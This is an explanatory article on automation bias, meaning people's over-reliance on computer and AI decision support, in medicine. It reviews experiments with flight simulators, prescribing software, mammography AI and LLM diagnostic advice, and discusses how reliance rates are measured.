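# Automation bias in medicine, emergency care and policing

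## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias occurs when a person relies on a computer system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves, and makes an error as a result. The system can be as simple as a cockpit warning or as complex as a program that compares faces, as long as a person still makes the decision. Software that recommends, ranks or warns in this way is called decision support. Psychologists coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s while studying airline pilots. Doctors, nurses, emergency dispatchers and police officers now use similar aids.

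*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes a hospital case. An elderly patient was admitted with new seizures, and the orders included 300 mg of Dilantin, an anticonvulsant. A member of the pharmacy staff typed "dil" to enter the order, was interrupted, and on returning picked diltiazem, a heart drug, from the drop-down list. The handwritten entry in the medication record correctly read Dilantin, but the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet showed the pharmacy's mistaken entry. The nurse noticed the discrepancy, assumed the screen was right, and gave the diltiazem. The next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

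### The basic terms

The nurse made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation or alert. An omission error means failing to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a prescriber overlooks an excessive dose because no warning appeared. Verification, which means checking a system's output against evidence from outside that system, guards against both. The nurse had such evidence in the handwritten record but discounted it, while in other cases people never look at the evidence.

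Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because one expects it to work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers disagree on whether it is distinct from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. The overlap is greatest for omission errors, since a missed problem looks the same whether the person trusted the system to flag it or was busy with another task.

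Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. These terms describe what people do without explaining why. A doctor who follows wrong advice may have checked it carefully and still missed the error, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Automation bias is hard to measure because the term refers to why an error happened, not only to the error itself.

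### From the cockpit to the laboratory

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays have replaced most of the dials. They defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which a display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down because of the message, yet later wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

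People also miss things without a computer, so the next step was to compare people with and without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison in a simple flight simulator, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

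The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for the unaided students. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), despite having accurate instruments in front of them, and almost a quarter obeyed all six. The unaided group received no instructions, so there is no matching figure, but its totals imply that it correctly handled nearly all of the events that came with wrong instructions for the aided group.

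Over all 100 events, though, the aided students did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but on Skitka's averages that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%, but still followed it. Whether "bias" is a fair word for following a source that is usually right is disputed. The unaided students got only 82% of the ordinary events right, so the events on which the aid failed may have been easier than the rest, which would exaggerate the unaided students' advantage on them.

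### The standard experiment

Many later experiments follow the same plan. People work through cases whose answers the experimenter knows, some with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs for nine invented scenarios. In the simplest scenarios, correct decision support reduced the prescribing errors they missed by 38.3% and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%, compared with scenarios without support. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi also used viewing times to measure checking, and found that people checked prescriptions less when support was present.

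The no-advice condition is needed because people also get hard cases wrong without help. Errors after wrong advice are evidence of harm only if they are more frequent than errors without advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Volunteers classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI was wrong about those with 60% dark cells. On these images, the groups with AI erred 32% and 35% of the time and the unassisted group 4%, so nearly all of the assisted groups' errors came from the advice. On images with the reverse mix, 40% dark cells, the AI was right, and the groups with AI erred 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 13% for the unassisted group.

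Comparing groups shows the average effect of advice but not which individual decisions it changed. To identify those decisions, experimenters ask each person to answer alone, then show the advice and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. But few people at work write down an answer before they look at the screen, and doing so may make them more stubborn or more careful. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people rather than professionals.

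### Two reliance rates, and the choice of denominator

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for the two-step design in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reprints the formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the system was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the system was right.
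- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the system was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the system was wrong.

Ideally, a person would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed the system's advice would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

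In an invented example, a doctor judges whether a disease is present in 100 cases, first alone and then after seeing a system's answers. The doctor's first answer and the system's are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the system is right in 20 cases, and only the doctor is right in the other 10. The doctor keeps every answer the system agrees with. Where only the system is right, the doctor switches in 15 of the 20 cases, so relative AI reliance is 75%. Where only the doctor is right, the doctor keeps the original answer in 6 of the 10 cases, so relative self-reliance is 60%. The doctor's score rises from 70 alone to 60 + 15 + 6 = 81 with the system, even though the doctor switches from a right answer to a wrong one in four cases.

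How large is the automation bias here? It depends on what goes under the line.

| What one counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right answers changed to wrong | all 100 cases | 4% |
| 4 right answers changed to wrong | the 70 cases the doctor first had right | 6% |
| 4 right answers changed to wrong | the 20 cases with wrong advice | 20% |
| 4 right answers changed to wrong | the 10 cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | 40% |
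| 14 final answers that match wrong advice | the 20 cases with wrong advice | 70% |

The 70% includes ten cases in which the doctor had made the mistake before seeing any advice. The traditional method counts these as over-reliance, but Schemmer's rates exclude them. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so "over-reliance" can mean different things in different papers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists further measures, including the share of final answers that agree with the system (89% here) and the share of initial disagreements in which the person gave way (63%). These two measures cannot show bias because they do not take into account whether the advice was right.

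The same spread appears in real data. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians make 736 decisions on dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer. The physicians switched rightly in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and held firm in 31 of 48 (65%). The 17 decisions in which they failed to hold firm are 35% of those 48 but about 2% of all 736. The 48 cases are the better test of behaviour, but they are few, so the 95% confidence interval on the 65% runs from 51% to 78%. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians' reliance was discriminating, because automation bias would push relative self-reliance (here 65%) towards zero. That is a very demanding standard for finding automation bias, because a person can check most of the time and still sometimes accept the system's answer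 instead of checking.

### The Goddard review and its 26%

An often-quoted estimate of the size of the effect comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review with a focus on healthcare. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis, sets out the review in full. The searches produced 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria and 30 concerned healthcare. Goddard pooled just four. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's mistaken interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

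People given faulty computer output made commission errors on 231 of 427 occasions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the control groups. After weighting, the risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Wrong advice therefore raised the risk of a commission error by 26% in relative terms, or about 12 percentage points in the raw counts. The 26% is not the share of occasions on which people follow wrong advice. The control groups are needed to separate the effect of the faulty output from errors people would have made anyway.

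This is thin evidence for such a widely cited number. Two ECG experiments, from 1995 and 2003, account for 77% of the weight. Only two of the four studies individually have a confidence interval that excludes no effect. The infusion study compares two ways of presenting an order and hardly tests advice. For one ECG study, which has less than a tenth of the weight, the counts in the thesis's text do not match those in its calculation. Goddard calls the analysis "small, indicative", which seems right. The direction of the effect is believable, but its exact size should not be applied to other systems.

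Another measure, which Goddard considers the clearest, is the "negative consultation", in which a person has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. Four other studies recorded this in 6% to 11% of cases. These are percentages of all cases, as in the first line of the table, so they cannot be compared with the 26%. They also lack a control, and some people will abandon a right answer on a second look even without a computer. In one of the four studies, 7% of answers went from right to wrong, while the overall share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%.

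Goddard ran the literature searches between September 2009 and January 2010. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 newer studies of people working with AI, with 19,774 participants in total. They found that automation bias varies with professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard the output is to verify, so a single overall percentage would not show these differences.

Every rate so far describes how people respond to wrong advice. How often an alert is wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all the cases a system examines that have what it is meant to detect. If ten people in a group of 10,000 have a disease, the base rate is 0.1%.

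Alert precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, ten of whom are sick. It flags all ten, but it also mistakenly flags 1% of the 9,990 healthy people, so it sends about 110 alerts and its precision is about 9%. Although the system classifies 99% of people correctly, someone who acts on every alert will be wrong about ten times for each sick person found.

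## Doctors who follow wrong diagnostic advice

Diagnosis is a good place to study commission errors because doctors who get a wrong suggestion from a computer can check it against evidence they already have, such as a medical image or the patient's history and test results. Most earlier studies tested software that marks a spot on a medical image or proposes a category for it. Many recent experiments use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which propose a diagnosis in fluent prose and give reasons for it.

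### Mammograms with a simulated AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Doctors use the category, which is not itself a diagnosis, to help decide whether a woman goes back to routine screening, returns early for another image or has a biopsy. What looked like an AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

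Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7%, 81.3% and 82.3% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, they were correct 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% of the time. Out of 12 mammograms, an inexperienced reader would get two to three right and a very experienced one five to six. The very experienced group had only five members, with more than 15 years' experience on average.

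The researchers, not an AI system, chose the suggestions. They displayed them in a mock interface with a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image), which appears in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Simulating the system let them choose where to put the errors. The ten correct suggestions at the start established the system's credibility and probably made the later errors more persuasive. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone.

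A bigger difficulty is that the study compared right advice with wrong advice and didn't include unaided reading. If inexperienced readers working alone would have got 55% of those 12 mammograms right, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. If they would have got 30% right, it lowered their accuracy by about 10 points. The results are compatible with either drop.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI falsely flagged an aneurysm on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced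 readers it stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but because the same readers rated the same scans both ways, the drop among inexperienced readers can be attributed to the false flags.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers rarely raised a false alarm because of an incorrect AI mark. A mark directs the reader to one spot, which takes a moment to inspect. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain much of the variation between studies. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so language models could be harder to supervise than image software. No study in the review tested that idea directly.

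### A language model with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

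MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces the trial's registration, which describes the scoring method. For each case, physicians listed three leading diagnoses and the findings for and against each, earning one point for every plausible diagnosis and every correct finding. They then named the single most likely diagnosis, which earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. Up to three next steps earned a point each, or half a point if partly correct. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from, and the total was converted to a percentage. The score depends heavily on whether the doctor ended up at the right diagnosis, because that answer carries so many of the points.

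Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points, and presumably larger among physicians who opened the recommendations. But part of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. The comparison group had good advice, so a physician who spotted an error, rejected the recommendation and worked alone could still score below a colleague who was given the right answer.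 A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

In the trial, 20 hours of training about AI did not prevent automation bias among doctors. The trial is sometimes read as proof that such training is useless, but it had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it could not show whether the training reduced the bias.

### Lower and higher estimates

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a much smaller number. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate shown. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. It was highly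 accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. One common sequencing method requires at least 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), participants were right alone but wrong with the AI, which was also wrong. In another 29, they changed from wrong to right with correct AI advice. Although these harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones, estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the average error was 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the AI.

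Both results can hold because a small change in an estimate can move it across a threshold. Suppose a sample contains 20% tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 22% and the AI estimates 34%. If the pathologist then moves halfway to the AI's figure, the final estimate is 28%, which is only eight points off but on the wrong side of the threshold. The participants moved roughly halfway. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44.

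Some participants would probably have crossed the 25% threshold on a second look without any advice, so the AI may not have caused all 38 of the errors that Rosbach and colleagues attribute to it. As with the negative consultations in Goddard's review, there was no control group for comparison.

In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately incorrect. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been right. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680).

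The participants had some sense of which recommendations were bad. Before any feedback on a case, they rated their trust in incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in correct ones. They also accepted correct recommendations far more often than incorrect ones, and about 66% of their decisions were right, compared with 48% for someone who accepted every recommendation. Even so, lower trust often did not lead them to reject the advice. Choudhury and colleagues caution that this pattern holds across the whole group and does not establish that individuals recognized an error and accepted it anyway.

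The finding that participants accepted about half of the incorrect recommendations is weak evidence about doctors. Most participants were nurses, whose work includes assessment and triage but who do not usually make the final diagnosis. A paid survey panel recruited them, and nobody checked their professional credentials. In one of the two sets of cases, the page moved on after 45 seconds, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers raises the acceptance rate for incorrect recommendations only slightly, to 52%.

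### Why the estimates differ

The system's error rate is part of the explanation. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and inexperienced readers chose the wrong category on 80% of those, or 24% of all their readings in the set. If the system were wrong 2% of the time and readers were just as easily misled, the figure would be 1.6%. However, readers might be more easily misled by a system that is rarely wrong, because someone who has not seen an error for months may stop looking for one.

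In the nurses' pilot, participants accepted half of the bad recommendations, even though the advice was wrong more often than it was right and they learned this case by case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found a similar difficulty among physicians. An AI system sorted fictitious patients by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated the patients and saw results indicating that the sorting was wrong, but struggled to learn from those results.

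Some errors are also more plausible than others, and the same error can be obvious to one doctor and believable to another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones. Residents in their fourth or fifth year chose the right management for 90.7% of cases with a correct estimate and 89.3% of cases with a wrong one. For residents in their first three years, the figures were 77.3% and 45.3%. Among the dermatology answers that Chanda and colleagues tested, a supporting citation also made physicians more willing to adopt advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

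Hard cases tend to mislead people and software in the same direction. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors reach the software's wrong answer on their own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using only cases chosen to be difficult. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

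When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in an estimated 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. On these estimates, about two-thirds of the apparent over-reliance would have happened without the advice. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The assistant helped overall, with the correct diagnosis among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

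It also matters whether doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice, because they might then be reluctant to change it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) found little such reluctance among clinicians who diagnosed pictures of the ear and then saw an AI's opinion. The AI disagreed with their first answer in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They deferred to it in 395 of those (79%), and the final diagnosis was right in 379 of the 395. Participants in the pathology study probably did not feel bound by their first estimates because of the two-week gap, so those estimates served mainly as a baseline for comparison.

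The ear study also shows that counting changes from right to wrong answers can overstate over-reliance. Clinicians made 46 such changes, or 3.5% of all assessments, and corrected 384 errors. But in 33 of the 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so over-reliance cannot explain the change. At most 13 changes, or 1% of all assessments, came from following wrong advice.

Much of the remaining spread comes from the denominator:

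| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong categories, out of readings with a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80%, by experience |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | First diagnoses that matched the AI's, out of consultations where the AI was wrong | 56% with advice visible, 39% with it hidden |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Acceptances, out of incorrect recommendations | 50% |
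| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answers turned wrong in line with the AI, out of all assessments | 7% |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | Right answers turned wrong after the AI disagreed, out of all assessments | 1% |

The last two rates would be higher if they counted only cases in which the person was right and the system was wrong. The Qazi trial does not fit in the table because its 14 points are a difference in marks, not a share of decisions.

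### Experience and time pressure

Experience protects doctors in most of these studies, though by very different amounts. The very experienced mammogram readers were still 37 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. The very experienced readers of brain scans did not react to false flags at all, and the advanced breast-imaging residents barely reacted to wrong risk estimates. The gap between junior and advanced residents was widest for cancers, where wrong estimates cut the junior residents' accuracy in choosing what to do next from 92% to 48% but did not lower the advanced residents' accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), trainees were right 0% of the time when the software was wrong, compared with 67% for fully trained clinicians. These figures are uncertain because the study had only about 20 participants,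 and none saw more than one case with wrong advice.

The likely reason is knowledge, since a doctor who can read the image well can check the suggestion against their own reading. The junior breast-imaging residents chose the right BI-RADS category in only 57% of cases even when the AI estimate was correct, while the advanced residents did so in 88%. Junior readers are also more easily led into a false alarm. When the suggested mammogram category was too high, inexperienced readers had an average bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

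Experienced doctors may take less notice of all advice, good or bad, which can make them less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's figure, but their analysis covers all the AI's estimates, so it does not show that experience made people better at spotting the wrong ones.

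The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4. Participants also gave more weight to the AI's estimate under time pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41. With only 19 errors in each condition, the difference in their size could easily be due to chance. The change in weight is more convincing because it draws on all 560 assessments.

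A countdown is also an unusual way to simulate hospital work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting. In the nurses' pilot, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 51% of incorrect recommendations and those without one accepted 49%, but the two groups saw different cases, so the comparison does not settle whether the limit had an effect.

### From simulated cases to real patients

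The experiments show that wrong advice can lead qualified doctors to a wrong diagnosis, but not how often this happens in a hospital. Doctors in the experiments have only the information in the written case, whereas in practice they can order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week. They also have more to lose when the patient is real. On the other hand, doctors in practice are tired and interrupted, they may use the same system for years, and nobody tells them after each case whether the computer was right.

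Doctors' accounts of their own habits are not much help in judging over-reliance on AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. People's behaviour in experiments suggests that over-reliance is more common than these answers imply.

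Records of actual decisions are better evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

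The rise in agreement could reflect growing automation bias, or it could reflect learning if the radiologists had been wrongly rejecting good findings at the start. Telling the two apart requires an independent check on which findings were correct. Suppose 30% of the AI's positive findings were false throughout and the radiologists initially rejected exactly those. By the second year they would have been accepting at least 18 false findings for every 100 positive findings the AI made. If only 12% were false, they would have been improving. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too insensitive a measure to detect a modest number of wrong diagnoses.

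The randomized trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* had an expert panel review 1,000 outputs in which an LLM had warned that something in the clinician's notes was wrong or harmful. The panel judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' own decisions unjustified in 71.6%. These totals don't show how clinicians responded to the 42 bad outputs, but even if they had followed every one, acting on unsafe advice would have been a far smaller problem than poor decisions made despite mostly sound advice.

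*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 clinics in Kenya, describes a similar imbalance. Clinicians ignored many beneficial recommendations, and they reported losing confidence in the tool after it gave responses that did not fit the case. An occasional bad answer can therefore do harm even when nobody follows it, because it can make clinicians more likely to ignore good advice.

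Wrong advice may nonetheless have begun to reach patients. Sánchez cites an opinion article from September 2026 that reported that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims that listed the use of AI in a patient's care as a possible factor.

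## Errors missed because the system raised no alarm

A doctor who gets a wrong suggestion has something to check, but when a system misses a problem, the screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. To measure omission errors, an experimenter has to plant a problem, keep the software from flagging it, and find out how many people would have caught it without the software.

### Missed prescribing errors

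In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students in the last two years of their degree took a test of this kind. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students were supposed to notice the dangerous medicine and leave it out.

In three scenarios, the software warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. In the remaining three, the software did no checking, and the students knew this. They could open a standard drug reference at any point. The instructions said that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against the reference.

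| Scenario | Missed the dangerous medicine: no support | Incorrect support | Left out a safe medicine: no support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3 medicines) | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex (8 medicines) | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Omission errors rose by 33.3, 24.5 and 26.7 percentage points. The paper reports these figures as percentages rather than percentage points, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. In the simple scenarios, 95 students missed the error with incorrect support and 55 missed it without support, a relative increase of 73%. Commission errors rose by 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 points, mainly because students without support seldom left out a safe medicine.

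Across all the scenarios, students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions without support, 78% with incorrect support and 8% with correct support. If those rates held, students would miss more dangerous prescriptions with a system than without one only if it overlooked more than about 59% of them. Hospital studies also suggest that such software helps overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites reviews in which electronic ordering and decision support reduced prescribing errors.

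The missing alert may not fully explain the rise in omission errors, because every scenario with incorrect support also contained a false alert. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have stopped looking because they thought the problem in that scenario was solved.

Interruptions and complexity made no significant difference to the errors students made with incorrect support. A busy ward could still be harmful, because the interruption in the study was easy to recover from. It was a single dose calculation that appeared while the student was reading about a drug, and the half-finished order was still on the screen afterwards. The complex scenarios contained 17 pieces of information instead of six, but students without support missed about as many errors in them as in the simple ones. The researchers acknowledge that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar.

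### What the students looked at

The software logged which drug references the students opened and for how long. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* to measure checking in the scenarios without interruptions. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it than when the software was off. When the software did flag it, they opened the reference about as often as when the software was off. A likely reason is that each alert linked to the reference for that medicine, so the students checked the medicines that were flagged.

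Students also read less when they had support. In scenarios where they opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no support, 26.6% when the support was incorrect and 18.2% when it was correct. Those who missed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time reading, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The evidence that support reduces checking is strong, because the experimenters controlled which support each student had. The evidence that less reading led to more errors is weaker, because students chose how much to read, and those who read more may have been more careful in other ways.

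Students often made errors even after opening the right reference. Among those who consulted the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still followed the alert. With incorrect decision support, 46% of participants missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that would have revealed it, compared with 35% with no support. Some of these students presumably read the page but did not understand what it meant for the patient.

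An earlier analysis of the same experiment tested whether the students were overloaded. Those who made omission errors instead had a lower cognitive load, meaning they were putting less mental effort into the task. ISMP describes a similar tendency in hospitals, where people may reduce their effort or shed responsibility when an automated system is doing the same job.

### Attention as an explanation

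In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both result from how people direct their attention. People have limited attention and tend to withdraw it from whatever a machine seems to be handling. If the machine then misses something, nobody is watching closely enough to notice. If it gives a wrong recommendation, the person looks at the contrary evidence too briefly or without taking it in.

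If this explanation is right, people should miss more when other tasks compete for their attention, which is where Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency. They should also watch a reliable system less closely than an unreliable one, as Bailey and Scerbo reported in 2007. Making software more accurate can therefore leave people less able to catch its remaining errors. Experts should be susceptible too, because their attention is also limited. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

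The attention account fits some of the results of the prescribing experiment. The students looked less when the software was on, and the account can explain how someone opens the right page and still misses the error. But the students had one task, no time limit and, in most scenarios, no interruptions, so competition for attention can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and colleagues prefer the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who choose quick and easy thinking when it seems good enough. This fits the low effort of students who made omission errors, but it fits commission errors less well, because students who obeyed false alerts put in as much effort as those who did not.

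The attention account also gives no measure of how much checking is enough. A person can sensibly check less when a good system is also checking, and will then sometimes miss an error. The account also doesn't explain why people differ so much. In the brain-scan experiment, false flags misled inexperienced readers but had no effect on very experienced ones. Parasuraman and Manzey say the outcome depends on the person, the situation and the system together, which is surely true but makes the theory hard to refute.

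### Cancers the software does not mark

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine indicates that a case is normal. Software can do this often in breast screening, where radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Images the software leaves unmarked are therefore nearly always free of cancer, and a radiologist who checks them less carefully will rarely miss one.

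The older evidence concerns computer-aided detection (CAD), earlier software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) found evidence that radiologists using CAD made omission errors. Current AI systems are more capable, so those studies are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect with them.

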